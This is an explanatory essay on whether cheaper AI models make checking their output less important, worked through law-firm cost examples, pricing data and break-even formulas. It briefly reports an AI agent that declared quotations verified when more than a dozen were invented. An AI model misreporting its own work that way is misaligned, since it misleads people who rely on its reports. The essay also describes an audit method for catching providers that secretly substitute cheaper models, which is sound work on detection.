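# Whether falling prices of AI models make it less important to verify their outputs

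## The claim and what its terms mean

People and companies increasingly buy text, software and analysis from artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the price of a given level of ability falls several-fold a year. The time of the lawyers, engineers and editors who check the models' output has not become cheaper in the same way. Some people think checking matters less now that good models are affordable, while others think cheap output makes it matter more. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "checking" and "important" to mean different things.

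*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that turns an input into an output such as a forecast, a label or new text. The models discussed here take in text and return text, code or actions on a computer. A provider is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it, whether or not it built the model. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download in the form of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so many providers can offer it and buyers can run it on their own hardware if that hardware is suitable. A benchmark is a standard test that compares models on a fixed set of tasks.

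### The claim and two replies

The strongest form of the claim is that falling prices eventually make it not worth paying a person to check a model's work. Buyers check that work because it may be wrong. When prices fall, the same budget buys a more accurate model, several attempts at one task for comparison, or a second model to look for mistakes. Each of these either catches errors without a person's help or lowers the error rate, meaning the probability that an unchecked output is wrong in a way that matters. Meanwhile, an hour of a lawyer's time costs as much as before. According to this argument, the buyer does better to stop checking once a lawyer would find too few mistakes in an hour to justify that cost, even if the model still makes some.

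The argument has no standard statement, and no recognised school defends it. The people who come closest to making it mostly describe their own habits. The programmer Simon Willison writes that as coding agents (models that write and run software on their own) become more reliable, he no longer reviews every line they produce, even for production systems. He presents this as a problem. A commenter on an internet forum describes a similar change outside programming. The commenter distrusted nearly everything the models produced in 2023 and 2024, then checked the sources less and less, and now asks several models the same question when the stakes are higher.

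The software company StrongDM went further and made it a rule. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) wrote, "Code must not be reviewed by humans," and added that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. StrongDM's agents run their code against written scenarios and revise it until it passes, so the company has dropped human reading but kept a great deal of checking, which it now pays for in tokens. Willison (2026) makes the compatible point that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change to software. The practice of these programmers supports only the narrower claim that checking by people has become less important.

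On the other side, the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart argues in Capital Gains' *Cheaper Production Makes Verification Expensive* that whenever media becomes cheaper to produce or distribute, verification becomes more important, though demand for it arrives late. In his account, readers trust a polished video or a properly typeset research paper partly because such things used to cost a lot to make, and they keep trusting them for a while after they become cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model in which automating work gets cheaper while human time limits how much of it can be checked.

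One of two objections to the claim's premises concerns the capability gap, the difference between the most capable models and the cheap or open-weight ones available at the same time. The price that falls so fast is the price at fixed capability, which is the cost of reaching a given score or finishing a given task with whichever model can do it. The frontier price, the cost of running the best model of the day, need not fall with it. Buyers with the hardest tasks want the best model, and mistakes in those tasks are also the most difficult to spot. If so, prices fall first for work that was already easy to check.

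The other reply concerns single-provider reliance, where a buyer depends on one company's models both to do the work and to judge it. A second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first, and two models from one company may share training data and blind spots. The technology columnist Cringely makes a commercial version of this argument. He describes a website that a team of cheap agents rebuilt for about eight dollars. One agent declared a couple of hundred quotations verified, and another, told to redo the work from scratch, found that more than a dozen were invented. Cringely grants that the self-check worked, but he argues that once everyone can say "we checked", saying so will not persuade a court or a regulator, who will want an auditor with no stake in the result. He gives no data, and some of his own readers complained that the column promotes a start-up of his, but finding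 an error is still different from convincing an outsider that none remain.

### Three kinds of verification

Suppose a law firm has 1,000 contracts to review for a client that is buying a company, and it pays a provider for a model's summary of each. "Verification" could mean at least three different activities here.

Output checking means finding out whether a particular answer, document, program or action is correct and acceptable. For example, a lawyer might compare an AI summary of a contract's termination clause with the clause itself. If the lawyer reads carefully, this shows whether that summary is correct, but the firm learns little about the summaries of its other contracts.

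Behavioural vetting means testing the model, before or during use, to learn how it tends to behave, including whether it cheats or invents facts. The firm might run the model on 50 contracts whose terms its lawyers already know and count the mistakes. Under Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's (ABA's) 2024 guidance on generative AI, a lawyer who tests a tool on a subset of contracts and finds the summaries accurate may not need to review the whole set by hand. But even if all 50 summaries are accurate, the error rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean close to 60 bad summaries in 1,000 contracts. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) also objects that the ABA's example ignores how much is at stake in the matter and whether the sample resembles the rest. It adds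 that the model, the software that reads the documents or a vendor's setting may change between the test and the real work.

Serving verification, which addresses that last worry, means confirming that the provider used the model, inputs and settings the customer paid for. A provider can save money by sending, say, one request in ten to a cheaper model and billing for the advertised one. Reading the summaries will not reveal this, because the substitute may summarise contract 417 correctly and the genuine model may get it wrong. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, calls such substitution "invisible in any single response".

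Auditing a provider with that paper's method is very different from reading contracts. The auditor sends the provider a batch of requests, runs a genuine copy of the advertised model locally, and measures how unlikely that model would be to produce each returned answer. Honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, which shift the scores of the whole batch together. The auditor therefore adjusts for a common shift before counting the answers that still seem unlikely to have come from the advertised model. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, the test had at least a 0.69 probability of catching a provider that substituted 10% of answers. It used 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents in charges, and took a few minutes of computing. The false-alarm rate did not exceed 7% for any of 26 honest services. The test failed almost completely in one setting, where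 the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the developer's own platform. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so a customer of a closed frontier model cannot use it.

As prices fall, a cheap second model may well help with output checking, but vetting can cost more relative to the price of what is being vetted. Cottier (2025) points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that a thorough evaluation of the newest capabilities costs millions of dollars a year, while those capabilities soon become cheap enough for almost anyone to use. Whoever wants to know what a capability can do before it spreads has to pay for the tests while the capability is still expensive.

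### Four meanings of "important"

The word "important" is also ambiguous. It may mean the value of one more check, the total loss that checking prevents, checking's share of the cost of finished work, or the harm that would follow if nobody checked. One of these can rise while another falls, as some invented figures for the law firm show.

Suppose an undetected error in a summary costs the firm $2,000. A lawyer's check costs $50 and has a detection rate of 80%, meaning it catches 80% of wrong summaries. At first, each summary from the model costs $10, and one in ten is wrong. Later, a better model produces summaries for $1 each, and one in twenty is wrong. The firm can now afford to summarise contracts it used to leave unread, so it orders ten times as many summaries. Lawyers check every summary in both periods.

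| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a summary | $10 | $1 |
| Summaries a year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Value of one more check, before its $50 cost | $160 | $80 |
| Total loss that checking prevents | $160,000 | $800,000 |
| Checking's share of the cost of finished work | 83% | 98% |
| Harm if nobody checked | $1,000 per five summaries, or $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The value of one more check is the error rate times the detection rate times the loss, and it halves because the error rate halves. Everything else in the lower part of the table goes up. So it could be accurate to say either that checking matters less at this firm or that it matters more.

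The result depends on the growth in volume. If the firm had stayed at 1,000 contracts, the total loss prevented would have fallen to $80,000 and the harm without checks to $100,000, and only checking's share of the cost would have risen. The totals rise when the number of outputs grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, and whether that happens in practice is an empirical question. A large potential harm also doesn't prove that checking is worth the money. If the error rate fell to 2%, each check would save $32 on average and cost $50, so the firm should stop checking. Errors in 10,000 unchecked summaries would still cost it $400,000 a year, twice what it stood to lose in the first period.

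*VEX-Bench* (2026) measured what it costs for models to write articles of misinformation and for an AI agent to fact-check them. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check. About two-thirds of the average checking cost was for web searches, which cheaper models alone do not reduce. The law firm's bill may also understate the total, because a document has more than one reader. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes that a scientific paper's author structures the argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it again.

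The legal profession has the best public record of harm from unchecked AI work. Covington's *Treat Generative AI Like a New Hire Not an Expert* (2026) cites researcher Damien Charlotin's database, which as of June 2026 listed more than 1,600 court decisions worldwide that address AI-fabricated material. The penalties include one of $10,000 with a referral to the state bar. The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, and it omits fabrications the courts missed. It does show that many people skipped a check that would have taken a few minutes.

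### How price could matter

The price of an AI model can affect the value of checking its output only indirectly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who has handed a task to AI and must decide how carefully to check the result. The gain from checking depends on the AI's error rate, the stakes, the chance of catching a mistake, and the cost of finding and fixing it, but not on the cost of running the AI. If the price of the law firm's summaries fell from $10 to $1 and nothing else changed, the case for checking contract 417 would be just as strong.

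Falling prices could most obviously make verification less important by letting a firm spend its savings on a better model. That model would make fewer mistakes, so each check would be less valuable. If the firm keeps the savings instead, the error rate does not improve.

The firm can also order three summaries of each contract and have a lawyer check only the contracts whose summaries disagree. This works to the extent that the mistakes are independent. It does little about correlated errors, which repeated runs or different models tend to make on the same questions. For example, if the scan of contract 417 is missing a page, all three summaries will leave out the same clause and agree.

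Cheap models can also do the checking. The economist Tom Cunningham predicts in *LLM verification* (2025) that documents will come with a checklist of properties that models have verified, and suggests that models may be relatively better at refereeing than at writing. In his example, models from three companies fill in the checklist, which partly addresses the worry about relying on a single provider. But cheaper checks are a reason to check more. In Cunningham's sketch, a person with many ideas of unknown worth gains more from each extra idea when it is cheaper to find out what that idea is worth, so cheap generation and cheap verification make each other more valuable. If automated checks succeed, lawyers may read fewer summaries while the total amount of checking increases.

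Higher volume raises the totals, as it did for the law firm. It affects any single check less directly, because the same lawyers have 10,000 summaries to review, and tired or hurried readers miss more errors.

The last route is through the provider's incentives, and it mainly affects serving verification. A dishonest provider that substitutes a cheaper model gains the difference in cost between the advertised model and the substitute. That gain grows when cheap models get cheaper and frontier models do not, and customers are less likely to notice the substitution because cheap models are also getting better. High official prices and regional restrictions also send buyers to unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and examined three popular ones closely. Of the 24 model offerings they tested,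 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Such checks are probabilistic and cannot prove which model was running, and the three services may not represent the other 14. The drop in quality was clear, though, with a Google model scoring about 84% on a benchmark of medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

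## Which prices are falling and which are rising

People who say models are getting cheaper may mean the price at fixed capability (the lowest cost of reaching a given score) or the frontier price (the cost of running the best model). They may also mean the price per token or the price per task. Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge several times more for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. The price per task is the total cost of one piece of work. These prices have often moved in opposite directions since 2024.

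### From tokens to tasks

Suppose the law firm's old model cost $10 per million output tokens and wrote 20,000 tokens to review a contract, so the output for one review cost 20 cents. A new model costs $5 per million, but it works through the contract at length before answering and writes 100,000 tokens, so the output for one review costs 50 cents. The price per token has halved, but the firm pays two and a half times as much for the output on each contract.

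Reasoning models have increased token use because they write out long working before they answer, and buyers pay for this working as output. Agents increase input use. At each step, an agent sends the model a record of everything done so far, so the model reads the same text many times. Providers discount this repeated text, called cached input, heavily, but there is so much of it that it can still make up most of the bill.

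In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cached input by 75%. But the new model used more tokens, and a task still cost 20% more than on its predecessor, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Those figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on each model and publishes the cost. Its Intelligence Index, revised in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. The company's cost per task is a weighted average over those tests.

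### The price of a given score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough estimate of the price of a fixed level of capability in *The Price of Progress*. They recovered price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and took the lowest price for each model. They multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. The result is the cost of a whole test, so it accounts for models that charge less per token but use more tokens.

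They then fitted a regression of this form:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

Here b measures how much more a better score costs at any one time, and c measures how the cost of the same score changes from year to year. The score is expressed in log-odds, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger improvement than a rise from 50% to 55%. The main estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer watching costs would ignore the rest.

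The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions and 11.7 on the mathematics, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise as 5 to 10 times. At the slower rate, a test that cost $100 would cost about $19 a year later. However, the 90% interval for science runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the central estimate drops to 3.8 when every model is included. For software repairs the central estimate is 4.7, but it comes from only 13 data points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall at all. This weakens the claim that falling prices make checking less important, because programmers have gone further than most in giving up human review.

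How fast prices fall also depends on the score the buyer needs. The cost fell 31-fold a year among models in the top band of science scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. An office whose questions a weak model could already answer in 2024 has saved much less than one with harder questions. This conflicts with the suggestion that prices fall first for easy work, though scoring well on exam-style questions is still different from doing the hardest work that firms now give to models.

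Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately to find out how much of the fall was technical. Competition among the companies that host such a model should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on science and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year. Without that saving, a roughly threefold yearly gain remains, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs. Prices fell faster in the market as a whole, especially on mathematics, which may mean that makers of closed models also accepted smaller margins.

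In 2025 the research group Epoch AI had estimated much faster declines. For six benchmarks, it found the cheapest model above a given score at each date and fitted a trend to those models' prices per token. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. For instance, the price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024.

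Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimate: they priced whole tests rather than tokens, their data leave out the market's earliest years, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason matters mostly because of reasoning models, which Epoch AI excluded since their long outputs make a price per token misleading. The second fits Epoch AI's data poorly, since its median rose to 200 when it dropped everything before January 2024. Small samples probably explain much of the upper end of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI fitted a trend wherever it had at least four models, and in one case the four covered less than eight months. Calculating a yearly rate from such a short period assumes that a steep drop would have continued at the same pace.

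Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower figure. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a very rough 5- to 10-fold fall per year and calls the earlier estimate less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025 an OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them, and in December a later one needed about 5 million. The later model's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

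### The price of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also found that while the cost of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the top-scoring model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once because better models can need more computing. If computing for a model becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new top model costs ten times as much to run. The exact rate of increase is uncertain because it rests on only five to seven data points per benchmark.

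Some of the improvement in scores therefore came from higher spending. At constant cost, science scores improved about half as fast as they appeared to, although the difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. The cost of running a typical new model on a benchmark stayed flat or rose, which fits Cottier's point about the expense of evaluation.

Frontier prices both rose and fell in autumn 2026. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times its predecessor's price at the time. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the two models the same index score but reports that a task costs 75% more on Astra. Astra did improve in a way the overall score doesn't show, guessing on 51% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 92% for its predecessor. On coding tasks, Astra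 cost about the same as its predecessor because it needed only a third of the tokens.

Two months later, both leading American companies lowered their list prices. Anthropic cut its top models from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI made the same cut with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even so, the top model in the Intelligence Index cost $26.54 per task, the highest of the 73 models with a measured cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The model read about a hundred input tokens for every token it wrote.

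These figures do not give a yearly rate of change for the frontier price, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its index, and costs per task are comparable only within one version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists that model at $1.67 a task. Its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) listed the same model at $3.26 by the end of September, although OpenAI had not raised its price.

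### Cheap and expensive models in late 2026

One company's models can differ greatly in price. In November Meta released Muse Ember, a small model it recommends for repetitive work such as extracting information and reading long documents (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder, a larger model from October that scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Wonder's list price in the table below is from *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed*, a page on a price-comparison site. The table uses version 5 of the index, with every model except GPT-6.2 Sol set to maximum effort, the setting that lets a model do the most work before answering.

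| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Muse Wonder | $4 / $20 | 44 | $6.95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (low effort) | $2 / $10 | 41 | $0.18 |
| Muse Ember 1.1 | $0.07 / $0.35 | 41 | $0.08 |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 36 | $0.41 |

List prices are a poor guide to what a task will cost. Haiku and Ember have the same input and output prices and the same score, but a task costs almost three times as much on Haiku because it generates about three times as many tokens and its cached input costs more. GPT-6.2 Sol costs nearly 30 times as much per token as Ember 1.1 but reaches the same score for a little over twice the total cost.

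Wonder is a better model than Ember, so Ember's fiftieth of the cost does not show a fall in price at fixed capability. Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta released in September, is a closer comparison. On Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page it scores 37, one point above Ember, and costs $2.39 a task, 17 times as much as Ember, though other companies may have sold that score for less. On 8 December Meta replaced Ember with version 1.1, which is the cheapest model with a score of 30 or more according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest price for a score of at least 36 thus fell from 14 cents to 8 cents a task in four weeks. That pace is very unlikely to last a year, because it would cut the price more than a thousandfold.

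Prices also fell quickly just below the frontier. Less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of Astra's score at under a quarter of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score in November at about 15% of the cost.

Models with the same score can still make different mistakes. Ember correctly answered only 21% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, the lowest share among models of similar overall ability, but it usually declined to answer the rest rather than guess. Ember 1.1 answers slightly more questions correctly but also guesses more. On questions it could not answer correctly, it guessed 24% of the time, up from 17% for Ember, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Sol left out key facts more often than its predecessor when answering questions about software, despite its higher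 overall score. Picking the cheapest model at a given score therefore does not guarantee a law firm a particular error rate on contracts.

### Whether the fall could reverse

Companies may be selling some of these models below cost to win customers. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Meta entered the paid market in July 2026 as a low-cost competitor, and a company that uses low prices to gain market share may raise them later to recover the money. Outsiders know little about the margins. Epoch AI thought shrinking margins might explain part of the earlier fall in prices but found no clear evidence of this.

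Open-weight models limit how far such a reversal could go. If one provider raises its price, another can host the same weights, so the price of a score that these models already reach should stay near the cost of the hardware. A chip shortage would raise that cost for everyone. But if it doubled the price of computing in a year while algorithms continued to improve threefold, the price of a given score would still fall by a third.

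Buyers who depend on one model have less protection from price increases. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that the lowest price of some older models rose when cheap providers stopped offering them, and they left these increases out of their estimates. A closed model's maker can also charge more for the next version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Prices seem more likely to fall more slowly than to start rising across the board. Epoch AI suggests that models below a certain size may be unable to do general work as agents, however well their developers train them. Many cheap models learn by imitating the outputs of larger ones, and they tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. If so, the price of dependable work has fallen less than the price of a given benchmark score.

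### What "models are getting cheaper" can mean

The price of a given level of AI capability is falling. The cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score probably costs several times less than the cheapest model that reached it a year earlier, though the evidence is weakest for software. But the cost of running the best model available rose steeply in 2024 and 2025, and a 20% cut in list prices in November 2026 is too small to show that this has changed.

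The price of a model that someone already uses also rarely falls. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose price per token changed after release. Buyers therefore get most of the saving by switching models, and new ones arrive quickly. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. If the law firm switches to a cheaper model, its test of the old model on 50 contracts provides little evidence about the new model's errors.

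## When a check is worth its cost

After switching to a cheaper model, the law firm has to decide again whether its lawyers should read the summaries. To do so, it has to compare the average cost of a summary with and without a check. The model's price has only a small effect on that comparison.

### The checking rule

If nobody checks a summary, errors cost the firm, on average, the error rate times the loss. If a lawyer checks it, the firm pays the checking cost every time. It also pays to redo the summary when the lawyer catches an error, and it suffers the loss when the lawyer misses one:

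cost without a check = error rate × loss

cost with a check = checking cost + error rate × detection rate × cost of redoing the work + error rate × (1 − detection rate) × loss

The check lowers the total when

error rate × detection rate × (loss − cost of redoing the work) > checking cost

The break-even error rate is therefore checking cost / (detection rate × (loss − cost of redoing the work)). In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives a closely related formula for a worker who can choose how long to look for an error.

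Suppose a lawyer's check costs $40 and catches 80% of wrong summaries, and an undetected error costs $2,000. The firm redoes a bad summary by running the model again, so redoing a summary costs the same as producing one. Each row of the table differs from the row above in one way.

| | Price of a summary | Error rate | Checking cost | Average saving from a check, before its cost | Break-even error rate | Worth checking? |
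|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | 5% | $40 | $79.80 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Cheaper production | $0.05 | 5% | $40 | $80.00 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Fewer errors | $0.05 | 2% | $40 | $32.00 | 2.5% | No |
| Cheaper check | $0.05 | 2% | $4 | $32.00 | 0.25% | Yes |

A hundredfold cut in the price of production raises the saving from a check by only 20 cents, because a caught error becomes cheaper to fix. When the error rate falls to 2%, a $40 check is no longer worth its cost, but a $4 check is. If the detection rate and the loss stay the same, AI progress makes a check less worthwhile only when the error rate falls by a larger factor than the cost of checking.

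When the firm stops checking at a 2% error rate, more errors reach its client. Before, 5% of summaries were wrong and lawyers missed a fifth of those, so 1% reached the client with an error, compared with 2% now. The firm still saves money, because checks and missed errors together used to cost it about $60 a contract and missed errors alone now cost $40. The client is better off only if the $2,000 per missed error includes the client's losses and the firm reimburses them. In Lijo's version, the worker spends less time reading as the model improves, and the share of finished drafts that contain an error stays constant until the worker stops reading altogether.

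The rule applies to one output at a time, but total losses from unchecked errors can still grow with volume, even if the error rate falls. The firm would lose $10,000 on 100 summaries at a 5% error rate and $40,000 on 1,000 summaries at a 2% error rate. A $4 check would save it $28,000 on the larger order, so higher volume gives the firm a strong reason to look for such a check.

### When the cost of redoing work matters

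Production prices matter more when little is at stake. Suppose an error costs $60 and redoing the work costs $27, about what a benchmark task costs on Claude Fable 5.2. Catching the error then saves $33. If the cost of redoing the work falls to 27 cents, catching it saves almost $60, so cheaper production nearly doubles the value of the check.

Often a person redoes the rejected work, so the model's price doesn't affect whether the check is worth its cost. People also reject good work by mistake. Suppose a lawyer rewrites every rejected summary by hand for $300 and wrongly rejects one in ten good summaries. At a 5% error rate, catching errors saves an average of $68 per summary, but needless rewriting costs an average of $28.50. That leaves a saving of $39.50, which is less than the $40 cost of the check.

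When each step of a job builds on the one before, cheaper steps can justify checking less often, because redoing work after a failed check costs less. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often to check an agent when a failed check means redoing every step since the last successful one. The best number of steps between checks is roughly the square root of c ÷ e, where c is the price of a check divided by the price of a step and e is the error rate per step. Suppose a check costs $4 and 1% of steps go wrong. The paper's exact formula then gives a check about every 18 steps if a step costs $1, and about every 46 if a step costs ten cents.

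They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. As they raised the assumed price of a check from that of one model call to that of 16, the cheapest interval between checks rose from 4 steps to 16, as the formula had predicted. Their policy still checks every stretch of work before accepting it, so cheap production makes checks less frequent but does not eliminate them.

A firm may also have several kinds of check to choose from. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) compares each check with the next cheaper one, and the more expensive check is worth buying only if the extra errors it catches make up for its extra cost. Suppose a quick $10 read catches 60% of wrong summaries. At a 5% error rate it saves about $60, while the full $40 check saves about $80. The full check is better than no check, but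 it costs $30 more than the quick read and saves only about $20 more, so the firm should buy the quick read.

A very high error rate can also make checking pointless. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that when a cheap check estimates how likely an answer is to be right, the best policy is to accept answers above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one, and pay for a stronger check only in between. If a perfect check costs $40 and rewriting costs $300, a lawyer should skip the check and rewrite any summary with less than a 13% chance of being right.

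### Choosing whether to use AI at all

The checking rule takes for granted that AI does the work. In the economic model of Huang and colleagues, the worker decides how much of the work to delegate as well as how carefully to check it. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, and sometimes gets it wrong. The net gain from checking is what they call the verification surplus:

verification surplus = AI's error rate × detection rate × (worker's stake × worker's own success rate − cost of working by hand) − checking cost

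The worker's stake is what they gain from success plus what they lose from failure. It excludes the cost of running the AI because the worker pays that whether or not the output is checked. The running cost affects only the choice between using AI and working by hand.

Depending on their abilities, workers do best working by hand, delegating to AI and checking the output, or delegating without checking. A small difference in ability can change which option is best. The gain from delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so a worker who benefits from delegating one task in ten benefits most from delegating all ten.

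In the main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%, the worker's stake is 14 units, and the AI costs nothing to run. By delegating without checks, the worker loses an average of 1.4 units per task (10% of 14) to worse results but saves the effort of doing the task. If two workers are both poor at spotting errors, the one who needs 1.5 units of effort per task delegates everything unchecked, while the one who needs 1.25 does everything by hand.

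The institution has a stake of 26 units and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. When the slower worker switches from manual work to unchecked delegation, the worker gains 0.1 units and the institution loses 2.15. A fall in the AI's price can cause this switch by itself. The worker does the job by hand when the AI costs 0.5 units per task, but delegates without checking when it is free. Cheaper AI can therefore lead to more unchecked work even though the value of each check stays the same.

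Better AI can also lower the quality of the work. Suppose a quick worker needs only one unit of effort per task and succeeds 75% of the time by hand, but is poor at spotting errors. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker does the job by hand. When the AI improves to 70%, the worker prefers to delegate without checking, and the success rate of the work falls from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the effect. The harm depends on the worker being better at the task than the AI. Once the AI is as good as the worker, unchecked delegation is no worse for the institution than manual work, though delegation with checks may still be better than both. They also fitted the equations to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right. With the AI's help,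 the clinician's average time per case fell from 173 seconds to 117. The fit implies that the clinician spent 107 seconds per case on checking and caught only 9% of the AI's errors, but the difference between 17 and 15 correct cases could easily be chance.

### Who saves the effort and who bears the loss

The same conflict of interest can arise at the law firm. Suppose an associate does the checking, values the effort at $40, and expects to bear a tenth of the loss from an error, perhaps through a smaller bonus. The associate then stands to lose $200 instead of $2,000, so the associate's break-even error rate is about 25%, ten times the firm's. At any error rate between 2.5% and 25%, the firm wants a check that the associate would rather skip. An associate who bills by the hour and fears dismissal over a single mistake may instead check too much.

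Huang and colleagues consider several remedies. If the institution can observe checking, paying workers for it leads more of them to check and reduces the harm from unchecked delegation. Giving workers part of the institution's gain from success helps with some workers but costs more than it brings in with others. Training workers to spot errors usually raises quality more cheaply than training them to work faster. A firm that pays for observable checking would have to make sure its associates read carefully, since an associate can leave a document open without looking at it.

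### Tests that cannot change a decision

AI agents that work with people or other agents also have to decide when to pay for a check. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven AI models 324 invented scenarios with stated odds and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two collaborators before the work began. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of those 74.

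Six of the seven models bought a total of 108 needless tests in those 32 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought none. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Another 61 tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision.

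Testing a collaborator is more like vetting its behaviour than checking its outputs, but the lesson applies to both. The law firm should not pay a lawyer to read a summary if it would send the summary to its client whatever the lawyer found.

Some models made the opposite mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped the test in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was worthwhile. Each model went through each scenario only once, and the scenarios included the odds and costs, which real buyers seldom know.

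### Irreversible errors and late discoveries

A check saves the difference between the loss from an error and the cost of redoing the work only if it comes before anyone relies on the output. Once an agent has sent a payment to the wrong account, finding the error may save almost nothing, so the check has to come before an irreversible step like this. Later steps also may not reveal the error. For example, Zhao and colleagues construct a task in which the steps after a wrong turn look just like the steps after a right one.

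If an undetected error would lose the firm $2 million, a $40 check that catches four-fifths of errors breaks even at an error rate of 0.0025%, or one in 40,000, so the firm should check almost regardless of how good the model is. But at a 5% error rate, the errors the check misses still lose the firm an average of $20,000 per output, so the work may be too dangerous to delegate even though the check is well worth its cost. The average also understates the harm of a loss that would bankrupt the firm, because a bankrupt firm can't earn the money back on later contracts.

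Errors that surface years later make checking look less valuable than it is. An overlooked termination clause may do no harm until someone tries to end the contract. If the $2,000 loss comes after five years and the firm discounts future costs at 8% a year, the loss is equivalent to about $1,360 today, and the break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to 3.7%. That adjustment is reasonable, but the greater danger is that the firm will underestimate its error rate because most errors have not yet come to light. The associate who skipped the check may also have left by then, and so have even less reason to care about the loss.

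### Unknown error rates

The firm can't look up a model's error rate on its own contracts, so it must estimate the rate from checked work. Lijo calculates how many consecutive clean checks would justify stopping. For 95% confidence, the number is about three divided by the break-even error rate. At a break-even rate of 2.5%, the firm needs 119 clean summaries if the check catches every error. If the check catches only 80% of errors, the firm needs 149, which cost about $6,000 to check at $40 each. A $4 check doesn't reduce the total, because the break-even rate is then ten times lower and the firm needs ten times as many clean results.

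Even a model with a 1% error rate would pass 149 such checks with no detected error only about 30% of the time. A firm that keeps switching models to get lower prices may never collect enough evidence to stop checking.

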